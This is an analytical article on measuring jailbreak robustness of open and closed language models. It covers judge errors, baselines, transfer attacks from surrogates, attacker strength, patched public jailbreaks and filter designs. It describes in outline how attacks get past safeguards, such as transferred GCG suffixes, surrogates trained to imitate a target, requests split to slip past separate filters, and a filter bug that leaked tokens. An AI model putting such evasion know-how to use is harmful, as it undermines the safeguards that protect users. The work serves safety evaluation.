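Even when two testers use the same number of tries, their measurements can be invalid, and one reason is that the "harmful" prompts may not be harmful. Chu and colleagues used 160 prompts that were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but some models answered more than 80% of the prompts in certain categories without any jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts, they found requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites sell subscriptions. They judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten prompts about political activity and clearly allowed answering two. The other seven were borderline.

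A model that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate, even though answering them is reasonable. If closed models refuse them more often, perhaps because their developers are more cautious about adult content, the test will make a difference in policy look like a gap in security.

Judges introduce a different error. If α is the true ASR, the ASR that a judge records will on average be

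recorded ASR = (share of real jailbreaks caught) × α + (share of safe responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

FAR.AI checked its automated judge against human labels on 600 responses. Timm and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe responses and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so it caught 76.4%. Apply those rates to one system with a true ASR of 90% and another with a true ASR of 10%:

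- 0.764 × 90% + 0.023 × 10% ≈ 69%
- 0.764 × 10% + 0.023 × 90% ≈ 10%

The judge's errors shrink the gap from 80 points to 59. The weaker system looks much safer than it is, while the stronger system's measured ASR is about right because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. As long as the error rates are the same for both systems, this judge will shrink any gap by about a quarter but won't reverse it. Anyone who knows the error rates can also calculate the true ASRs from the measured ones.

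#### When the errors differ between systems

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it records an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other. The formula gives these figures because the judge catches 76% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses for the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. Reporting that the judge is "80% accurate" on both would hide this difference in its errors.

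Open and closed models could easily produce such a difference. Suppose a jailbreak has a true ASR of 10% on both a local model and a hosted one, and the judge catches 80% of the successes on each. The local model's safe replies are long and discuss the topic, and the judge wrongly flags 20% of them. The hosted system mostly returns short block messages, which the judge never flags. The recorded ASRs are then 26% and 8%. (These numbers are invented, but a standard block message is surely easier to classify than a page of careful evasion.)

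In a real example that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one attack with two judges and got opposite rankings of two models. A rule-based judge recorded success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge recorded 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

FAR.AI broke down its judge's errors by model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, but the results show that this is hard to do for robust models. The judge missed 24.7% of the jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those on Grok 4.3, so missed jailbreaks can't explain a difference between those two models' attack success rates. Timm and colleagues couldn't calculate a miss rate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 because the final labels contained no jailbreaks of either model. Human labellers had first marked five GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks, all of which the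 judge had missed, but a second, blind review reclassified all five as safe. That review covered only responses on which the judge and the first labels disagreed, so it could lower the measured error rates but not raise them.

The 23.6% also depends on how FAR.AI drew its sample. Timm and colleagues chose the Grok and Gemini responses so that their judge had called about half of them jailbreaks, and most tests have a different mix. If the judge missed 23.6% of jailbreaks in every run, even an attack that always worked would score only about 76%, barely above FAR.AI's 75% bar for a universal jailbreak. Yet 385 of the 500 expert-built attacks on Grok 4.5 cleared that bar. The judge must have missed a smaller share of jailbreaks in those runs, so the 69% in the worked example only illustrates the error and shouldn't be used to correct the leaderboard.

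### Why a rate under attack needs a baseline

If a model answers 20% of requests both with and without jailbreaks, the jailbreaks have had no effect, but the measured attack success rate is still 20%.

The MLCommons benchmark, whose first full results came out in October 2026, builds this comparison into its main measure. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight open-weight models. They sent each prompt plainly and then again with jailbreaks applied, and used the same judge throughout. The result is the Resilience Gap:

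Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain prompts − share of safe responses to jailbreak prompts.

Across the eight models, the unsafe response rate rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. Attributing the full 18.65% to the jailbreaks would overstate their effect, because more than half as many responses were already unsafe without them.

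The baseline matters even more within categories. Under attack, the models gave unsafe responses to 16.67% of prompts about violent crime and 17.67% of prompts for sexual content. Without an attack, the rates were 1.56% and 20.31%. So jailbreaks accounted for nearly all the unsafe responses about violent crime, while the sexual content rate was slightly lower with jailbreaks than without.

The Resilience Gap isn't enough by itself either, because it is zero both for a model that answers every harmful request and for one that refuses them all. The baseline also depends on the choice of prompts. Maple and colleagues kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models in a screening round, and favoured those that most models handled safely. The 11.08% is therefore a reference point for these prompts and is little guide to how models handle harmful requests in general.

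#### Three models that did better under attack

The Resilience Gap differed sharply between the smaller and larger models. The three smallest had a mean gap of about 21 points. If 7.57 is a plain average of all eight models, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. Three of them, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a positive gap of 3.3 points.

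It's tempting to conclude that these larger open-weight models resist jailbreaks well. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations and can't yet choose between them:

- The model recognised the jailbreak and refused.
- The model couldn't decode or follow the disguised request, so its reply was harmless.
- The model gave a harmful reply in disguised form, and the judge failed to understand it.

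Only the first is a security strength, and it may have a drawback, since a model that has learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak might also refuse harmless requests in an unusual format. The results by attack type are at least consistent with some failures of understanding. Role-play and template attacks had a mean unsafe rate of 35.7%, and attacks that wrapped the request in a structured format had 32.8%. Encoding tricks and most of the other types had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the overall baseline. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises could separate the explanations. If a model answers those correctly, it can evidently decode them, so its failure to answer the harmful ones would be a refusal.

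Small gaps may also be noise. Each model's baseline is calculated from 264 responses, so a baseline near 11% has a margin of error of almost four percentage points, not counting mistakes by the judge.

In a set labelled by people, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, so nobody can use them to correct its results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses, and an even larger share of unsafe ones, would record an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, but this judge recorded 18.65%. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than typical ones, since they all came from jailbreak attempts and the benchmark presumably contains many plain refusals. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but they consider the judge stable enough to rank systems.

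An earlier release of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points. The models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed between releases, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop to 7.57 as an improvement in safety. Comparing an open model's ASR from one paper with a closed model's from another involves the same differences, but these comparisons usually don't come with a warning.

The benchmark has no closed models yet. Maple and colleagues left them out because a company's terms of service may forbid adversarial testing, and because sending prompts to an outside company would make the prompts harder to keep secret.

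### What an average over attacks hides

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these differences. It used AI agents to turn published jailbreak papers into working code, then ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

GPT-5.1, a closed model, had an average ASR of 29.5% across 30 attacks. Six of the attacks never worked, while the most successful worked 94% of the time. The average is the expected success rate of an attacker who picks one of the 30 at random, but it greatly understates how often an attacker who knows which one to use can succeed.

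The open-weight gpt-oss-120b had an average attack success rate of 9.13%, the lowest of the ten, and half of the attacks never worked on it. In this test, which used one judge and one set of prompts, its average was 20 points lower than that of a closed model also from OpenAI. The difference shrinks to 12 points if we compare each model's worst result instead, because one attack succeeded against gpt-oss-120b 82% of the time.

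The gap between open and closed models can be almost any size, depending on which attacks are tested. One attack succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, none to gpt-oss-120b and all to Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. A paper that tested only this attack on one open model could report that open models are perfectly secure or completely insecure, depending on the model. Attacks that disguise a request as code, a query or a specification had an average success rate of 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on gpt-oss-120b. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants may be more exposed to these attacks because they have to be good at handling structured requests, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

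An average over 30 attacks gives each published method equal weight. Real attackers don't choose methods that way, and nobody knows the right weights, so in Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the conditions remain undefined. Publishing the result for every attack, as Fang and colleagues do, at least lets readers apply their own weights.

Implementations of the same attack can differ enough to change its success rate. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues built one version from the paper's text alone and another with help from the original code. The mean ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. Much of the difference came from details the papers didn't spell out, such as default settings. A 20-point gap between models tested in different papers could therefore come from differences in how programmers implemented the same attack.

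Attack success rates also depend on when the test was run. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) published the prompts from their attacks on several models. When they retested the same prompts from one attack on OpenAI's GPT models in June 2024, the success rate had fallen substantially, to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched its service. The choice of server made little difference, since running the same open model through a hosting company instead of locally changed the success rate by at most 1 to 3 percentage points.

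#### Changing only the system prompt

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the model and the attack fixed and changed only the system prompt. Their main test used five prompts that give the model a personality, one for each of the "Big Five" traits in psychology. None of the prompts mentions safety. The team prepared three kinds of attack on seven open-weight models in their default state, then ran the same attacks with each system prompt.

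For four of the models, one of the attacks produced these ASRs:

| System prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2% | 14% | 88% | 90% |
| Openness | 14% | 38% | 84% | 82% |
| Conscientiousness | 58% | 14% | 76% | 86% |
| Extraversion | 16% | 18% | 80% | 38% |
| Agreeableness | 10% | 6% | 72% | 52% |
| Neuroticism | 44% | 22% | 72% | 72% |

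Llama 2 7B looks far more robust than Llama 2 13B in the default state, but far less robust with the conscientiousness prompt. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B look equally weak by default, but their attack success rates (ASRs) are 42 points apart with the extraversion prompt. Personality prompts don't always change ASR in the same direction. Under a different attack, one cut Llama 3.1 8B's ASR from 54% to 2%.

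Personality prompts are a little artificial, so Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts shared online. Llama 2 13B's ASR started at 14%. A prompt to act as a philosophy tutor raised it by 50 percentage points, and a prompt to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10. The personality prompts changed how well the attacks worked, but harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under any of them. No trait was consistently safe or dangerous across models and attacks.

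Park and colleagues' broadest claim is that at least one of the five personality prompts raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. This compares the best of five results with a single default result, so some increases would appear by chance. Each ASR is also based on only 50 requests, so one extra success adds two percentage points. But chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 2% to 58%.

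A tester who runs open weights controls the system prompt, but a closed product may add instructions the tester can't see. These could raise or lower the product's ASR for reasons unrelated to its training or filters. The size of this effect on current closed models is unknown, since all seven models in the study are open-weight, several generations old and no larger than 13 billion parameters.

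## How much of the gap is attacks failing to transfer?

Even with the same judge, system prompt and number of tries, a tester treats open and closed models differently if they attack the open models directly but test the closed ones with transfer attacks developed on an open surrogate.

### Why testers attack a stand-in

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known attack that needs a model's gradients, adds a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request and keeps altering the string to make a compliant answer more likely. In *JailbreakBench*, GCG used about 256,000 queries per harmful goal. Even if GCG didn't need gradients, sending that many queries to a hosted service would cost a lot and might get the account banned, so testers run the search on a downloaded model.

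*JailbreakBench* ran GCG directly on two open models, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, and then tried the strings optimized on Vicuna on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also ran a random-search attack, which adapts its prompt to each target, including the closed models. Both attacks used the same 100 goals and the same judge.

| ASR | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% (transferred) | 4% (transferred) |
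| Random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

GPT-4 looks 76 points more robust than Vicuna under GCG but only 11 points more robust under random search. Transfer doesn't explain all of the difference between these gaps, because random search also started from a hand-tuned template. GCG can also fail without transfer, as it succeeded only 3% of the time when run directly on Llama 2. Still, GCG's 4% success rate on GPT-4 is a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker could have jailbroken the model. The same paper warns that attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR of a defended one.

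The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on the surrogate that also work on the target. Some researchers divide by all the attacks they sent instead. Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks, 40 work on the surrogate, and 10 of those 40 also work on the target. The transfer rate is 25% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

Public jailbreaks are also a kind of transfer attack, since someone developed each one on whatever model they had at the time. CAISI's 30 public jailbreaks and most of the building blocks in FAR.AI's leaderboard were developed this way, although nobody deliberately chose a surrogate.

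### What makes an attack carry over

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for ways to predict transfer among 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, then collected ten responses to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A jailbreak's strength on the surrogate was its average score over the ten responses. It succeeded on the target if at least one of the ten responses there scored 0.5 or higher.

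They also measured how similarly two models represent text internally:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and record each model's internal activity about four fifths of the way through its layers.
2. For every prompt, list the 100 other prompts that the model represents most similarly.
3. Divide the number of pairings that appear in both models' lists by the number that appear in either.

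A result of 1 would mean that the models agree completely about which prompts are alike. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

Angell and colleagues found that an attack's strength on the surrogate predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more similar. Strength was never a poor predictor for highly similar pairs, and it also predicted success well for some dissimilar pairs. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

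Similar models might share weaknesses for some other reason, such as similar training data, so the team also tested whether making models more similar improved transfer. They trained each of three surrogates to imitate a target from another family, using the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate then succeeded more often on the target in all three pairs. GCG attacks developed on the retrained surrogates also transferred better than those developed on the originals.

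An attacker could therefore build a better surrogate for a closed model by asking it only harmless questions, which a filter for harmful requests should not block. How well this would work on a hosted service is unknown, because all the targets in the experiment were open-weight models. The similarity measure requires access to both models' internal activity, so a tester whose attacks fail on Claude or GPT can't use it to check whether the surrogate was a poor match.

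In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model when a GCG string works. They generated 10,000 strings on each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. For each model they calculated a refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Earlier research had found that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and that subtracting it suppresses refusals.

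Three things correlated strongly with transfer. Strings transferred more easily when the request activated the refusal direction only weakly to begin with, and when the string pushed the model's activity strongly away from that direction. Shifts at right angles to it mattered too, but less, and by an amount that depended on the model. Ball and colleagues used these findings to modify existing attacks and raised their success rates.

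Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted much less well whether a string built for one would work on the other. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity nearly doubled the odds of success in Qwen, where the effect was largest, but raised them by only 6% in Vicuna. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in any model.

Strings made on Llama 3.2, the better-defended model, worked on Qwen more often than strings made on Qwen worked on Llama. This suggests that an easily jailbroken surrogate may produce weak attacks. Ball and colleagues describe Vicuna, the surrogate used to get GPT-4's 4% in *JailbreakBench*, as easy to jailbreak. A harder surrogate might have produced a higher number for GPT-4, though neither study tested this.

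### Closed models in a transfer test

Closed models also had the lowest transfer rates in *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *JailBound* developed attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and tested the same attacks on other models. The average rates were 20.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 36.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six open models had rates between 41.2% and 60.6%.

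Wu and colleagues list filters, other safeguards in the service, model size and differences in safety training as possible causes of the gap. Their experiment doesn't isolate any of these, and they decline to read the gap as a ranking of robustness. The attack may also be poorly matched to the target. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents text less like Qwen than Llama does, an attack fitted to Qwen could fail on Claude even if no specific defence stopped it. All of these causes produce the same recorded result, a failed attack, so separating them would require a log of what the service blocked, or a direct attack on each closed model for comparison.

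Wu and colleagues also developed separate, direct attacks on each of the six open models. The rates below are their results averaged by type of attack. "High-value" attacks are meant to jailbreak the model reliably. "Sensitive" attacks are meant to find a point where small changes switch the model between refusing and complying.

| Average success rate | High-value attacks | Sensitive attacks |
|---|---|---|
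| Six open models, attacked directly | 61% | 46% |
| The same six, by transfer from Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | 56% |
| Three closed models, by transfer from Qwen2.5-14B | 23% | 35% |

If a researcher used the high-value attacks directly on the open models and by transfer on the closed models, the gap would be 38 points. Using transfer for both groups would reduce it to 17, so more than half of the gap would come from attacking the two groups differently. This assumes that the transfer rates, like the direct ones, count every attack and not just those that worked on the surrogate.

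With the sensitive attacks, the same mistake would make the gap look too small: 11 points with mixed methods, compared with about 21 when transfer is used for both open and closed models. So readers can't apply a standard correction for transfer to a published gap. Even the gaps of 17 and 21 points could include some failed transfer, since the closed models may resemble Qwen less than the open ones do. The open models are also small, with 6 to 9 billion parameters.

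The table fits poorly with Angell and colleagues' finding about strength. High-value attacks generally did better in direct tests, but sensitive attacks transferred better to every target. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller relative of the surrogate, also had the second-lowest transfer rate of the six open models. The results may differ because Angell and colleagues' main data came from ready-made prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues optimised theirs against the surrogate. Optimisation can make an attack stronger by exploiting quirks that other models don't share. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they conclude that strength on the surrogate may not be enough to predict transfer.

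### When the attacker is weaker than the target

A direct attack can also give a misleadingly low ASR if the attacker is weak. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as attackers, after removing the models' own refusals so that they would cooperate. Each attacker wrote a prompt, received feedback on the target's reply and tried again, up to 25 times per goal. The team tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, with 29 targets in total, and used the best of four attack methods for each pair.

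To measure capability they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They converted each model's score *p* into log-odds, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. The median relationship across most of the targets was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79.

The best attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. For that attacker, the formula predicts these ASRs:

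| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 85% | 5% |

Panfilov and colleagues then compared the curve for open Qwen2.5 models with results for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, and found a close fit. All of these closed models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than any attacker, so the curve predicts a low ASR for them whether or not their weights are public. Some of the gap in tests like this may therefore come from using a weak model as the attacker. Filters may also have contributed, since the closed models' results came from complete services.

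A stronger attacker would raise the predicted ASR, and strong attackers are now easier to get. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download these models and remove their refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did with older models.

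Three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, however, were much more robust than their MMLU-Pro scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to intensive safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend again.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a much weaker relationship in data from a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. Scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. The contest and the capability-gap study used different attacks and capability tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But the curve is a safer guide to automated attackers like those Panfilov and colleagues used than to skilled human attackers.

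### Old attacks

Published attacks also become less effective with age. *JailbreakBench* found that AIM, a popular hand-written template, worked on 90% of goals with Vicuna and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The testers think OpenAI probably patched it because it was so popular. AIM also failed every time on Llama 2, though Meta can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Meta released Llama 2 a few months after the template appeared, so it may have trained the model to resist AIM, or the model may have resisted it without such training. Either explanation could also account for the zeros on the GPT models.

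OpenAI later shortened StrongREJECT, the benchmark that supplied Angell and colleagues' 10,329 prompts, because too many of its attacks had stopped working. When OpenAI adapted it to test GPT-5.2 for the *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), it removed the examples to which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently responded safely. The shorter test is better at telling new models apart, but its scores can't be compared with results from the full set.

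A fall in ASR after a patch means better protection against people who can only copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it's much less informative about people who can invent them. When a tester sends an attack from 2023 to a closed service in 2026, the company has had three years to respond. The developer of an open model released in early 2024 had less than a year, no matter when the test takes place. Using attacks newer than both models avoids this problem.

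### How long experts need

AISI's testers attack closed systems directly and invent new jailbreaks when old ones fail, so failed transfer and outdated attacks can't explain their results. They look for universal jailbreaks and measure how long an expert takes to find one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the AISI team, describes two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to break with a public attack the team already knew, while the second took more than seven hours.

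AISI's report adds that both tests concerned biological misuse, that the second required a new universal jailbreak, and that the effort required rose about fortyfold. The testers broke every system they tried. The forbidden information they extracted was nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have supplied.

The time experts needed to jailbreak a model also varied a lot among closed models. Davies gives roughly five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests on the same model. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI found that open-weight models took far less time to jailbreak than well-defended closed models, but about as long as closed models from less careful providers or less protected kinds of request.

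Failed transfer therefore can't explain the whole gap. The best-defended closed models still took experts hours to break with attacks developed directly on them. For many other closed models and subjects, closed models have little or no advantage over open-weight ones when attacked directly. The comparison is a bit unfair to open models as a test of jailbreaks alone, because an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals instead of looking for a prompt that gets past them.

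Davies calls expert time a rough metric, and it's hard to tell from the seven hours how long an outsider would need. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. Companies have also helped AISI's testers. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its biological safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also turned off some protections so they could test others separately. AISI doesn't name the two systems in its comparison, so it's unclear whether the testers had such access to either.

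More recent tests have found no system that resists jailbreaks indefinitely. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six hours for cyber requests and the seven for biology don't show a trend, since a company may defend the two subjects very differently.

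According to its system card, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. (GPUs are the chips that run these models, and OpenAI counted in hours of an older Nvidia chip, the A100.) AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, as the security company Penligent reports from the same card. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own and outside tests.

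### What zero successes prove

FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks included no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. To see how much this rules out, let *p* be the share of attacks in the pool that would work. The chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on *p*, at 95% confidence, that FAR.AI used for its minimum cost:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.3%.

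The pool has more than 100 million valid combinations, though, so even with a result of zero it could contain 300,000 working attacks (0.3% of 100 million), many of them probably near-copies of each other.

The calculation also assumes that the test would have detected any universal jailbreak it sampled, but FAR.AI's screening rounds or judge could have missed some. If the procedure catches only a share *s* of universal jailbreaks, the bound becomes roughly 0.3% / *s*, so catching half would double it to 0.6%. Nobody knows *s* for the strongest models, since FAR.AI has no confirmed jailbreaks of them.

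Smaller tests provide weaker evidence. AIM succeeded on none of 100 goals with GPT-4, but its true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%. The result also doesn't show whether other attacks would work.

The bound applies only to the pool of attacks a tester draws from, however many they draw. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI found none. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because the jailbreak may use a technique that isn't among FAR.AI's 67 building blocks, or a combination too rare to turn up in 1,000 draws. If one combination in a million worked, 1,000 random draws would have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. An expert doesn't have to draw at random, and can instead study how the system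 responds and revise the attack accordingly.

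## How much of the gap is the work of input and output filters?

When an attack fails on a closed model such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, a filter may have stopped it before the model generated anything. Outsiders can rarely switch that filter off to measure its effect, but Anthropic has done so with its own models. In one of its tests, filters cut the success rate of chemical weapons jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. That drop is nearly as large as the 86-point gap NIST reported between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and American models. Filters lower success rates much less in subjects they don't cover, and they can lose much of their effect when attackers adapt to them.

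### What filters receive and what they do

An input filter scores how likely the user's prompt is to be harmful, and the service blocks the request if the score is above a threshold. Many filters are language models trained on examples of harmful and harmless text.

Services usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, so an output filter has to assess unfinished text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic filter that estimates, after each token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The service cuts the reply off once the estimate crosses a threshold, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared. During testing, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply, and one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on that bug.

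An attacker can get past separate input and output filters by breaking a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by getting the model to reply in terms that make sense only to someone who has seen the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's solution, an exchange classifier that checks the reply together with the prompt as the reply is generated.

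A monitor of internal activity, or probe, works on numbers instead of text. The main model computes thousands of internal values *a* for every token, and the probe multiplies each by a learned weight *w* and adds them up:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The service averages the score over recent tokens, so a single spike doesn't block a reply. Probes need very little additional compute because they use values the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate filter model needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

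Reasoning monitors are among the more expensive filters. Some are language models that reason about an exchange before judging it. When Xin and colleagues used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a filter, it took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample, whereas LlamaGuard, a small filter model from Meta, took 0.03 seconds. Other monitors check the main model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports one reason to do so. In a few tests, the summarised reasoning contained sensitive material that the final answer had correctly left out.

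Anthropic's newer system combines a cheap monitor with an expensive one:

1. A probe screens every exchange while the model is replying.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also assesses the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 55% and the language model 45%, and flags the exchange if the result is too high.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. So fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that reached the second stage would have ended in a refusal. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one uses only a little computation.

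After flagging a request, a service can block it or route it to another model. Routing makes an attack success rate harder to interpret, because the judge may be scoring an answer from a model other than the one named in the results.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's first prototype shows both effects. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten target questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product.

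For the next version, the team chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals under fixed limits. They also gave the filters many more examples of harmless content. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million conversations, compared with roughly 440,000 for the prototype. The 3,000 hours of attacks therefore tested a much stricter system than Anthropic could practically deploy.

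### One model, with and without filters

Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming programme and ran them on versions of the same system with different protections:

| Protections | ASR |
|---|---|
| No refusal training, no filters | 16% |
| Refusal training only | 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output filters | 0.5% |

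Refusal training removed two points and the filters removed 13.5. The two-point figure probably understates what training does, because the attackers wrote these prompts to get past a model that already had it. But they were also trying to get past the filters, which still stopped nearly everything.

A model with refusal training and no filters had an ASR of 14% in the first test and 86% in Anthropic's chemical weapons test, mostly because the prompts differed. Many attackers in the first test had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model gave no harmful answer. Anthropic removed such prompts from the chemical weapons test. We can adjust for them in the first test by dividing its results by 16%, the unrestricted model's ASR, which gives about 88% without filters and 3% with both. (This assumes that every prompt that worked on the trained model also worked on the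 unrestricted one.) After this adjustment, the two tests agree closely, despite their different subjects and filters.

The chemical weapons filters faced 5,681 attacks using techniques that were not in their training data. The filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Open-weight models can have filters too. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) put input and output classifiers around the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. Their best classifier was Gemma 2 9B, a general-purpose open model that they prompted with a few examples rather than trained for the job. With this filter, three existing attacks had an ASR of 0% on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests.

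The team got that zero with each filter set to refuse 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. They also found that a later attack designed for layered defences often succeeded against the same pipeline. Several off-the-shelf open filters did badly even against the simpler attacks, so you can infer little about a system's robustness from the fact that it has a filter.

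#### Six filters compared

Xin and colleagues tested ten attacks on seven open and closed models, with six filters. At least one filter could detect nearly every kind of attack. Without a filter, TAP, an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt, succeeded 98% of the time on the open model Mistral 7B.

| Filter | TAP attacks that passed the filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
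|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 28% | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 8% | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 11% | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 1% | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard achieved its 2% but also flagged every harmless request. LlamaGuard offers a much better compromise. The harmless requests were deliberately close in topic to the harmful ones, so these false-alarm rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic and aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%.

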